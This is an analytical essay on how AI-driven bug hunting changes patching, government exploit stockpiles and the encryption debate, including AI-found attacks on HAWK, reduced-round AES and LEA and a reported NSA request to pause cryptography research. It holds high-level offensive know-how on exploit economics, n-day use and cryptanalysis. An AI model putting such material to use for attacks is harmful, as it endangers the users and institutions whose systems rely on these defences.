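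Organisations have to install all these patches, and *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to do it. Large organisations normally test a patch before installing it widely, since a faulty one can stop systems that staff and customers depend on. When hundreds of patches arrive at once, these organisations have to test less or wait longer to install them.

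Some patches may have been tested too little. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite a Wall Street Journal report that linked the outages to hurried patching. The timing suggests a connection, but a general link to hurried patching doesn't establish which patch broke which system. If administrators respond by delaying the next updates, agencies and criminals will have longer to use the flaws those updates fix.

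Attackers may also be getting faster. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 hours in 2026. However, the US government's catalogue doesn't show the same acceleration.

No public source counts how many machines have installed the new patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a flaw as patched as soon as the maintainers' fix has landed, and Mosk's data also stop at the vendor's fix. The gap between a fix and its installation is probably widest for software inside other products. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly impersonate a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it, but many of those devices will stay vulnerable until their manufacturers include the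 new version in an update and the owners install it.

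## Whether agencies will run out of exploits

If vendors work through their backlogs, the products that agencies most want to break into may have no usable flaws left. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thinks this could happen within about two years. In *Everything is about to “go dark”*, Green (2026) worries that AI will make software "much too secure" and that American police and intelligence agencies will suddenly lose much of their ability to access people's data. He is glad that software will be safer but fears what governments will demand in response.

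### Green's argument

Green begins with *The Wire*, a 2002 television series in which Baltimore detectives tap drug dealers' payphones and disposable mobiles. A detective from 1989 would have recognised everything they did. Within ten years those methods were failing. Around 2010 Apple began encrypting the data on iPhones with a key derived from the owner's passcode. A year later it added end-to-end encryption to its text messages, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices could decrypt them. By 2016 nearly a billion people were using WhatsApp, which encrypted messages the same way by default.

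James Comey, then director of the FBI, called this "going dark". In 2014 he asked for a national conversation about what companies could do, or be compelled to do, to make messages readable to investigators. Two years later the FBI went to court to force Apple to help unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case when an outside firm got into the phone without Apple's help. After that, investigators had less reason to demand that Apple build a way into a phone if they could buy one elsewhere.

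Green expects AI to take that option away, because models will find the remotely exploitable flaws in major software and vendors will fix them faster than programmers create new ones. Agencies depend on these flaws, so they would lose their access, and governments would then require companies to build access in. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, points out that agencies that buy hacking tools would be competing with the AI systems vendors use to remove the flaws those tools need.

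### Whether models find the flaws agencies use

The kinds of flaws that models find support Green. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws discovered with AI lead to remote code execution, which lets an attacker elsewhere run commands on the victim's machine. Intelligence services usually want this ability.

The security researcher Hamid Kashfi has objected that people don't report everything they find. Suppose models help outsiders find 1,000 flaws in a phone, and the outsiders report 900 of them to the vendor. The phone becomes much safer, but the finders might sell the other 100, which could be more than brokers saw before. Agencies would then have more exploits to choose from for a while. How long this lasts depends on whether the vendor's own models find the same 100 flaws, because exploits already bought would then soon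 stop working.

A vendor also can't tell when it has found all the bugs in its software. *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) cites the researcher Halvar Flake's comparison of bug hunting to fishing in a murky lake. When the fish stop biting, the lake may be empty, or the fisherman may have the wrong rod. An agency with a different method or a stronger model could still find bugs that the vendor missed.

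Saxe's main objection is that some flaws aren't visible in the code. For example, a hospital might intend only doctors with US citizenship to read patients' records, but its database also lets in nurse practitioners. If nobody wrote the rule down, a model can't tell from the program that this is a mistake, and someone at the hospital may have to decide what the rule should be. Saxe contrasts such cases with memory errors, like the unchecked picture size in the invented messaging app, which a model can recognise as mistakes without any information about the organisation that uses the program.

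This objection applies to some targets much more than others. Exploit chains for phones rely heavily on memory errors, which Saxe expects cheap AI to find and fix with little human help. He also describes ways to neutralize such errors without finding each one, for example by rewriting a finished program so that it checks for memory corruption as it runs. Mistakes in controlling who can see which data are more common in the databases and file-sharing systems of ministries and companies. An agency might therefore lose access to a diplomat's phone but still be able to read the diplomat's office files.

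Some people hope to settle the matter with formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property. A proof might establish that the messaging app never writes outside the memory it has set aside, whatever picture arrives. Saxe replies that every proof rests on assumptions. In his example, a program is proved harmless as long as the data it receives is safe, and it downloads its data only from trusted websites. If an attacker takes over one of those websites, the program is no longer safe, even though the proof is still correct. Modern services also combine programs from several organisations that don't show each other their code, so nobody can verify the whole service.

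Saxe makes a good case that agencies will always find flaws somewhere, but he doesn't show that they will find them in an up-to-date iPhone. Green's argument depends only on the major products becoming secure.

### Whether vendors fix flaws faster than new ones appear

Early experience at Microsoft suggested that vendors could not keep up with the bugs AI was finding. In a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August 2026, Renee Dudley and Doris Burke describe a recording of an internal meeting in mid-May. A manager told engineers that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them and that they were in "a mad dash" to close the gap. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents at work. That total is more than twice the number of flaws Microsoft had been publishing each month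 for all its products.

The meeting in May is a better guide to the transition than to what a rich vendor can eventually do, since by October Microsoft was releasing more than 1,400 fixes a month. In March three well-known figures in the industry, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, warned that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them. Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, reports that they expected a "perfect storm" in the attackers' favour over the next two years, almost the same period in which Green expects attackers to run short.

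Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security, and the researcher Luna Tong have also questioned Green's timing. The two forecasts are compatible if a glut comes first and a shortage later. During the glut, finders have more flaws than vendors can repair, and an agency can collect exploits cheaply. But the agency can't save them for the shortage, because vendors will remove those flaws along with all the others.

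Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points to a longer-lasting problem: AI-written code has flaws of its own. Companies now produce far more code, and people review less of it line by line. If new flaws appear as fast as developers fix old ones, agencies will not run short of exploits.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that defenders who use AI will have the advantage in the long run. Models that get better at finding mistakes should also get better at avoiding them, and a company can have a model check new code before any customer runs it. The paper acknowledges that this is the optimistic view and that several unknowns will affect the contest. Custom software that AI writes on demand for a single company complicates the prediction. An agency might easily break into such a program, but the exploit would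 work against only one target, so there would be little point in stockpiling it.

The best reply to Galperin is that hacking a phone usually depends on flaws in the operating system and the layers beneath it. Apple and Google add comparatively few features to that code, and it changes more slowly than apps do, so AI searches can remove more flaws than programmers introduce. Flaws in an app don't help an agency much if it can't escape the app's sandbox. A shortage of flaws in one layer can therefore make a whole exploit chain impossible, even when the other layers have many.

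Green's forecast is thus most plausible for phones, where police most need exploits, and perhaps for browsers. It is least plausible for the bulk of business software.

### A stockpile that turns over faster

Even if Green is right that exploits will stop working much sooner, agencies won't necessarily run out, because they may be able to replace the ones they lose.

If an agency adds g exploits a year and loses them at a yearly rate r, its stock S grows until losses equal additions. At that point rS = g, so

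S = g / r

If an agency finds 20 exploits a year (g) and loses them at a rate of 0.059 a year (r), the rate implied by RAND's estimate of a 5.7% yearly loss, its stock settles at about 340. If r is ten times as high, the stock settles at about 34, and the agency would have to find 200 exploits a year to keep it at 340. At the higher rate, an agency that started with 340 exploits and kept finding 20 a year would still have about 200 after one year, 130 after two and 50 after five.

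A stock of 34 exploits may be enough. It could supply eleven chains of three, if the exploits fit together. The average life of an exploit would fall from 17 years to 20 months, which is still long enough for an operation that takes a few weeks. An agency that wanted to watch the same ministry for five years would need about three exploits in succession, with each one ready before the previous one failed. Intelligence services that depend on long, unbroken access would suffer more than police forces that want to copy one phone.

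The time it takes to build an exploit matters much more when the rediscovery rate is higher. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated six to eighteen months, during which someone else may find the flaw. At a rate of 0.059 per year, only about 6% of year-long projects would fail for this reason, but at ten times that rate, 45% would. If AI cut the work to a month, 5% would fail even at the higher rate. An agency that builds exploits quickly also needs fewer in reserve, since it can wait until it has a target and then look for a way in.

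So far g and r have been separate numbers, but both depend on the same pool of flaws. When vendors search harder, they destroy exploits the agency has and leave it fewer flaws to find. To include both effects, let a be the number of exploitable flaws that programmers add each year, v the yearly rate at which vendors find and fix each flaw, and s the yearly rate at which the agency finds each one. The pool then settles at a/v flaws, by the same reasoning as before, and the agency holds a share s/(s + v) of them.

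In the following table, programmers add 200 flaws a year, v is 0.059 and the agency searches at one ninth of the vendors' rate. These numbers are invented to match the example above.

| Case | Flaws in existence | Agency finds per year | Agency's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3,400 | 20 | 340 |
| Vendors search ten times as fast | 340 | 2 | 4 |
| Vendors and agency both search ten times as fast | 340 | 20 | 34 |
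| Both search ten times as fast, and programmers add ten times as many flaws | 3,400 | 200 | 340 |

When AI helps both sides equally, the agency still loses nine tenths of its stock. It searches ten times as well in a pool one tenth the size, so it finds 20 exploits a year, as before, but loses them ten times as fast. If the agency gets no help from AI, it is left with four exploits, which is close to what Green predicts.

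It would also be nearly impossible for the agency to avoid running out by finding 200 exploits a year. In the first three cases, programmers add only 200 flaws a year, so the agency would have to find every one as soon as it appeared. The agency keeps its 340 exploits only in the last row, where AI-written code brings ten times as many new flaws. Galperin's objection therefore affects the outcome more than how much computing power the agency buys.

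The model does not account for differences in how hard flaws are to find, or for exploits lost for reasons other than vendor fixes. An agency that specialised in flaws that AI misses would do better than the table suggests, because those flaws would last longer than average. Leaks and discoveries by rivals would make an agency do worse than the table suggests.

### Who gains from faster searching

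Vendors have several advantages in securing their own products. They have the source code, the history of past bugs and engineers who know what each part should do. They can also search a program for bugs before they release it, when nobody outside has seen it, and only they can change the code for every user.

An agency has an advantage because it needs only one working route into its target's systems, while Microsoft has to protect every feature that any customer might use. The agency may know from earlier spying which version of a program a ministry runs and how the ministry has configured it. It can also buy or capture the same equipment and build a copy of the target's network to test exploits on. This private access is most useful for rare hardware, which outsiders can't easily test.

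Computing power helps both agencies and vendors find flaws, but spending more doesn't create new ones. The $5 million a broker offered for a WhatsApp exploit would pay for almost fifty experiments like Epoch AI's on Firefox, but spending a similar amount on Chrome produced nothing. A wealthy agency can try more models, for longer, on harder targets, and it may get stronger models than outsiders can. But its extra spending yields less each time the vendor fixes another batch of flaws.

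By June 2025, DeSombre Bernsen had found that zero-day exploitation was already becoming harder and more expensive, which left suppliers with "feast-or-famine" contracts. A small firm might spend a year on one exploit and go unpaid if a patch arrived before the sale. That risk grows when exploits last a shorter time, so sellers will presumably ask for more money in advance or sell subscriptions instead of single exploits. DeSombre Bernsen describes American purchasing as fragmented and risk-averse, and contrasts it with a Chinese system that outsources the work and funnels the results to the state. A state that collects flaws from many searchers should cope better when each flaw stays usable for less time.

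Less capable buyers, such as poorer governments, may gain exploits even as the best agencies, such as the NSA, lose them. The Atlantic Council notes that only a handful of spyware vendors had the talent for iPhone zero-days, and that Apple had made their work harder with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts features attackers often abuse. AI tools can now help at every stage, from scanning code to finding ways into a system, so a vendor with moderate resources can do work that once needed rare experts.

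### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA is better placed than most agencies to keep finding exploits. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. It also reportedly uses Mythos and has had Anthropic engineers working there.

The NSA could be using the model for defence, espionage or both, since it protects classified government systems and spies on foreign ones, and a search for flaws in Windows begins the same way for either purpose. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* lists intelligence agencies among the organisations that sought the model to scan their own networks and fix what they found. It would be surprising if an agency that also needs exploits never used the model to look for flaws in its adversaries' networks, but this is inferred from the agency's job rather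 than from evidence of what it has done.

A company engineer who helps an agency run a model may learn which products the agency searches and which results it values, even without seeing a finished exploit. Relying on a company's model and staff therefore adds a group of people who could reveal the agency's interests. The seriousness of this risk depends on what the engineers can see, which isn't publicly known.

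Mythos has reportedly been tested against classified NSA systems. Such a test would measure the agency's defences but wouldn't directly measure its stock of exploits. A system is called classified because of the information it holds, and it may be old and badly patched behind the barriers that separate it from the internet. A model that starts inside those barriers has skipped the hardest part of a real attack. Outsiders can't compare the result with the public tests unless they know where the model started, what help it had and whether anyone was watching for it.

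### Substitutes for exploits

Green's argument also assumes that agencies depend on remotely exploitable flaws in current software. Police often don't, because they already have the phone. In October 2026, Schneier on Security (2026) relayed a 404 Media report about Magnet Forensics, whose GrayKey device unlocks phones for law enforcement. According to the report, Magnet had found a way around a protection that restarts an iPhone after 72 hours without use, which makes it harder to break into. Such tools also rely on flaws, which AI may remove as well, but an attacker who can connect a cable to a phone has more ways to attack it than one who can only send it a message.

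Other agencies can use flaws that vendors have already fixed. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes a Windows XP machine still running at an airport because other software on it depends on something older than the iPhone. Attackers don't need a zero-day to break into such a machine. Ellis argues that AI lets one operator build and launch n-day exploits against tens of thousands of these targets, while defenders wait for committees to approve each change. In November Google reported an AI framework that exploited patched flaws without human input, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026).

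One of Europe's largest police operations probably relied on an n-day. EncroChat sold expensive encrypted phones, almost exclusively to criminals, until French investigators broke into the network in 2020. this week in security (2026) summarises a Computer Weekly investigation which found that the French had used an Android exploit called Bad Binder. NSO Group had used it earlier to install Pegasus. Google had published details of the flaw in October 2019, but EncroChat's phones were evidently still vulnerable when the French used the exploit.

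As more people install updates automatically, an agency that depends on n-days will increasingly be limited to targets who are careless about updating. The agency also gains an interest in slow patching, which conflicts with the government's advice to hospitals to patch quickly.

An attacker with a stolen password doesn't need a software flaw. Saxe points out that many devastating hacks exploit people instead of bugs. If an official types a password into a convincing copy of the ministry's login page, the attacker can get the same emails that an exploit would have reached. Stolen passwords work well for email and files stored with a cloud company, but less well for messages that are readable only on the phone. The access also ends when the official changes the password or the company notices a login from an unusual place.

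An agency can also tamper with a product before the target receives it. Soghoian recalls that the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described the NSA placing backdoors in hardware and in technical standards. The FBI later secretly ran an encrypted-phone business, Anom, which copied its customers' messages to investigators until 2021. AI searches of software threaten these methods less than they threaten exploits, at least when the product's maker cooperates. But these methods take years to set up, and one discovery can ruin the whole operation and the supplier's reputation.

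Finally, an agency can order a company to hand over data it holds. Backups without end-to-end encryption, location records and lists of who contacted whom are often enough to solve a crime. A court order costs little and doesn't weaken the software's security. But it applies only to companies under the court's authority and to data those companies can read, so it is more useful to the FBI than to a foreign intelligence service.

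The hardest remaining case is an up-to-date phone that investigators don't have, belonging to a careful person in another country. Losing exploits would hurt investigations there, and none of the substitutes is reliable. It is unclear how often police face this case, because so little about their hacking is public. In August, according to *weekly wire 6* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Greg Casar asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the government's use of spyware and hacking tools against Americans. A review could show how much agencies would lose without exploits.

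### The case for and against mandated access

If exploits run short, Green expects governments to demand mandated access, a legal requirement that companies build products they can open for investigators. American telephone companies have been subject to such a law since 1994, when Congress required them to make their networks ready for court-ordered wiretaps.

*The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (Preneel, 2026) fairly summarises the usual argument for extending lawful access before criticising it. The argument is that police exist to protect society, courts have always been able to give them access to information, and a change in technology shouldn't take that away. Comey, in *Encryption, Public Safety, and "Going Dark"*, argues that with universal strong encryption "bad people can communicate with impunity". He accepts that Americans may decide that the benefits outweigh this harm, or that no workable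 compromise exists, but he wants them to know about the harm when they choose.

A less familiar but stronger argument for mandated access is that hacking under a warrant gives the police an interest in leaving flaws in everyone's software unfixed, and it pays an industry whose tools have repeatedly reached criminals and hostile states. Access through the manufacturer could require a court order and a record of each use, without any need to keep flaws secret. If hacking has been the alternative to mandated access, people who dislike both should at least compare them.

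The evidence of need is weak, however. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 phones in 2017, but Preneel cites a Washington Post report from May 2018 that the true number was far smaller. There is no comparable figure for investigations that failed because of a locked phone, rather than becoming slower or more expensive.

Green warns that required backdoors would weaken American systems just as defenders are finally learning to protect them, and would give foreign adversaries new ways in. Telephone networks already provide examples. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders turned on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of several US telephone companies and copied information that the police had requested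 under court orders.

Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, suggested in 2018 that an industry able to develop driverless cars could surely design devices that were both secure and accessible under a court order. Better AI makes it harder to provide that access through a backdoor disguised as an ordinary flaw, because a rival company or foreign intelligence service would soon find it. The access would have to be an acknowledged feature, protected by a secret key that nobody could discover by reading the code.

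Security then depends on the people and machines that guard the key. Even the NSA couldn't keep EternalBlue secret. Thousands of American police departments would want to use a phone key, some every day. It would help if the manufacturer held the key and opened phones only on request, but its staff would have to tell real orders from forged ones under time pressure. Other governments would ask for the same service, and a company that sells phones in their countries would find it hard to refuse them all.

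Even a secure system for required access would restore only part of what agencies had lost. Serious criminals have already paid for special phones from EncroChat, and they could switch to foreign or free software without the required access. Some wouldn't bother to switch, and the police would catch them. The gain for foreign intelligence would be even smaller, because an American law doesn't reach a Chinese phone or a Russian ministry's own messaging system, and foreign governments would have a new reason to avoid American products. The NSA would still need exploits for the targets it cares about most.

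Green's fear of the consequences is better founded than his prediction about politics. Congress has debated phone encryption since 2014 without requiring companies to provide access to encrypted data, though it had less reason to act while the police could buy tools to break into phones. Other governments have demanded access while exploits were still available. In early 2025, more than a year before Mythos appeared, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups, and in response Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users.

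## When companies find weaknesses in encryption

Agencies often use exploits to get around encryption. In 2026 AI companies found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects messages sent between phones. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, whose codebreakers could use them, and did not tell the public which encryption methods are weak.

### Why a weak method is hard to replace

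Suppose the invented messaging app encrypts its messages with a published method that thousands of other products also use. A patch can fix a programmer's mistake in implementing the method, like the one in the wolfSSL library, but a weakness in the method itself is present in every correct implementation. The app's maker can only switch to another method, which works only once the recipient's phone supports it too. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) cites an estimate that a new method takes 10 to 20 years to come into general use. The estimate is from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian encryption standards.

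Messaging apps combine two kinds of encryption. A symmetric cipher, often the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), scrambles the text with a secret key that both phones hold. Public-key encryption lets two phones agree on that key over an open network, even if they have never been in contact. Related public-key methods produce digital signatures, which show that a message or software update comes from its claimed sender.

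Public-key methods are more likely to fail than symmetric ciphers. Each relies on a calculation that is easy to do and hard to undo, such as multiplying two large prime numbers, and mathematicians know only a handful of suitable calculations. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, Green (2026) argues that too few people have studied these problems to rule out better attacks, even on the older problems. Symmetric ciphers have less structure to exploit because their designers deliberately make them messy.

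Since 1994 mathematicians have known that a large quantum computer could break the public-key methods in common use. Nobody has built one large enough, but NIST has already chosen replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that rely on different mathematical problems. Organisations are now moving to them.

A patch protects a phone from the day its owner installs it, but a new encryption method does nothing for messages that somebody has already recorded. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years until everyone has switched to a new method, and z the number of years until someone can break the old one. The last message sent with the old method has to stay secret until year x + y, so if

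x + y > z

an eavesdropper will be able to read some messages too soon. Take diplomatic cables that must stay secret for 25 years, and an attack that arrives in ten. Even if the ministry switches tomorrow, an enemy who has recorded its cables will be able to read those of the past 15 years while they are still sensitive.

Signatures are different, because a forger can't use a new attack to affect signature checks that have already happened. But many devices check the signature on each software update with a method built into the hardware. In its December guidance, the NSA (2026) warns that such methods may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so the owner may have to replace the device.

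Codebreaking is also much harder to detect than hacking, because an agency can decrypt recorded communications on its own computers. So a secret weakness in an encryption method should outlast most exploits, unless someone else finds it.

### Two earlier attempts at secrecy

In the 1970s IBM, with advice from the NSA, designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a symmetric cipher that the US government adopted for unclassified data. By 1974 the designers knew of a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and compares them. If some differences between the encrypted versions appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal parts of the key. IBM chose the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack but didn't explain the choice, and some outsiders suspected that the NSA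 had hidden a weakness in them.

Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained the silence twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). IBM and the NSA had discussed the matter and decided that publishing the design reasons would reveal the technique, which worked against many ciphers, and would reduce America's lead over other countries in cryptography. By the time Coppersmith wrote, two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, had worked out the technique independently and published it in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). They found that DES was unusually resistant to it, unlike FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese telephone company NTT had introduced in 1987.

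The secret lasted about 16 years, far longer than a typical software flaw stayed secret in RAND's data. The secrecy mainly harmed people like FEAL's designers, who built new ciphers without knowing about an attack that the NSA understood. People who used DES lost little, because their cipher already resisted the attack. Other secrets of the period didn't last as long. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British agency GCHQ, devised a public-key method in 1973, and American academics reinvented it four years later as RSA, which is still widely used.

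The NSA also tried to see academic papers before publication. Its director, Bobby Inman, warned in 1979 that open publication on cryptography could harm national security. The American Council on Education then brought together a group of academics and an NSA lawyer. The *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (1981) recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency, which could ask them to change or withhold them. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

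Some researchers took part, but the arrangement depended on the cooperation of everyone who had a copy. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Xerox researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed to the agency's request not to publish it, but a reviewer passed it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. Two companies that keep a discovery on their own computers can honor such a request more reliably than a scattered academic community could, though they can't prevent others from making the same discovery.

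### What Anthropic published in July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes attacks that Mythos Preview found on two methods. One is HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review and was a candidate for a NIST standard. Roughly speaking, HAWK hides a simple grid of points in hundreds of dimensions by rotating it, and an attacker has to work out the rotation. Mathematicians had proved in 2025 that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make this much easier, but nobody knew of one until Mythos Preview found it. The attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the researcher supervising the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

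The other target was AES, which repeats the same scrambling step 10 times in its most common form. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer repetitions, called rounds, to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved on a 2013 attack against seven rounds. It also attacked LEA, a cipher for small devices. The HAWK and AES figures below come from *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a commentary that draws on the research papers:

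| Target | Steps in the best earlier attack | Steps in the new attack | Why real systems stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | at most 2^108 | Still impractical, and HAWK is not in use |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | at most 2^182 | Still impractical, and HAWK is not in use |
| AES, 7 rounds | 2^99 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | The full cipher has at least 10 rounds |
| LEA, 13 rounds | 2^86 | under an hour on a desktop computer | The full cipher has 24 rounds |

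Reducing 2^150 to 2^108 cuts the computation needed to attack HAWK-512 by a factor of about four trillion, but the attack still requires far too much to be practical. The HAWK designers' rougher method gives an even lower estimate, near 2^81, though nobody has tried the attack at that size. The researchers did take only a few hours to break a deliberately weakened version that the designers had published as a challenge. Keys about twice as long would restore HAWK's strength, but it would lose the efficiency that made it attractive. Green thinks HAWK is now very unlikely to become a standard.

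The AES result is much less important. The attacker must get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion messages a second. Anthropic describes the attack as 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, but that figure counts only the computation after the attacker has collected the messages. A variant that balances the work of collecting messages against the computation improves on the 2013 attack by a factor of about six.

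For codebreakers, the LEA result may be the most interesting of these. Thousands of people have tried to break AES, but many ciphers in military radios, industrial equipment and national standards have been studied much less. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that models have broken two complete designs, SpoC and KINDI, neither of which became a deployed standard.

Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. An attack that recovers a real key is easy to check. When an attack is impractical to run, researchers can only check the argument that it would work, and Green warns that models produce many convincing arguments that are wrong.

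Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. In the same post, it asked what researchers should do if a model broke a method already in use, and said that academia, government and industry should all help answer that question. Within months, the company had to address a version of it privately.

### Private warnings and a reported request

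Most of what is publicly known about the months that followed comes from anonymous sources. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the government and the AI companies had been in talks since the summer. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They have since confirmed that they reported weaknesses to the government, but have not confirmed exactly when they found them.

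The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, attributes it to the Trump administration, and says it is unclear whether every laboratory complied. His account makes the first more credible, but both may rely on some of the same sources.

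Faisal cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI systems on problems that could break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The timing fits a request from the NSA, but OpenAI could equally have acted on its own.

Two people familiar with the disclosures told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version of RSA that protects many websites. If they are right, the most alarming rumours of that week were false.

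### The public statements of December

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a quantum attack against lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. Many people confused this work with the private discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the published attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. The attack doesn't help an attacker who has only ordinary computers.

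Two days later the NSA advised everyone who runs national security systems, which include those holding classified information, to speed up the move to post-quantum methods immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The disclosures added urgency to an existing plan. The agency had announced post-quantum measures for the same systems around the end of September, citing an executive order (NSA, 2026), and the measures already had a deadline of 1 January, as Otto reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

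On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the statement and adds that the NSA's guidance tells operators to remove several encryption methods, some widely used by websites. But the guidance describes these as methods the government had not approved, so the list doesn't identify the weaknesses. Eight large technology companies endorsed the faster move.

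Outside experts had little information, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly anyway.

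On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

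The companies neither mentioned a request to pause nor announced a pause. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, which suggests that some of the research continues. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House promoted their statement and that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, praised cooperation between the companies and the government.

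*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI. The agency could have asked for a pause in one narrow kind of research without slowing AI in general, so its denial and the anonymous accounts may both be partly true. The existence of the weaknesses and the warnings is beyond dispute. The request to pause is likely but unconfirmed, and its exact terms are unknown.

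### Whether delay helps

Hardly anyone in this debate wants the companies to publish working attacks now. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure that gives people time to replace weak methods, but she opposes slowing the research.

The risk of theft is the best reason for a pause. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Peter Williams, the Trenchant manager, had to take exploit components from his employer to sell them, but a researcher might simply memorize the main idea of a mathematical attack. A foreign intelligence service that obtained it could use it to decrypt years of recorded traffic without the victims noticing. If only a few people work on such attacks, fewer people can leak them and fewer computers need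 protection.

Goldwasser replies that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but recent events support her. An anonymous preprint dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, described a different and weaker attack on HAWK. A researcher later said that GPT-5.6 had produced it with little human guidance. NIST had publicly asked people to examine that part of HAWK, which partly explains why both teams chose it. But RSA and the other common methods are also widely known to be worth attacking. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, though they have not said whether these were the same.

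Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years because few people outside the agencies were looking for such attacks. Even now, AI Frontiers estimates that only a few thousand researchers are active in cryptography, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one post-quantum method. AI models can add far more hours of work than these researchers can, and companies in several countries have such models.

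A short delay can still be useful. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cryptanalysis by six to eight months, as they do in hacking, outsiders might repeat a discovery made in autumn 2026 by the middle of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, so secrecy might last just long enough for them, but it would not last long enough for a hospital or power company that needs ten years to switch. The lag could be longer if the attacks need computing power that few have, or much shorter if someone steals the attacks.

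Stopping the research would also leave people less sure that the new encryption methods are secure. Several candidates in NIST's review have already failed, including SIKE, which researchers broke in 2022 using an ordinary computer for about an hour. In July Green said this was the ideal time for a new ability to break codes in public, because organisations are still changing methods and can avoid a bad one. A small, well-guarded team could do much of this checking, but only if it could publish its findings about the new standards.

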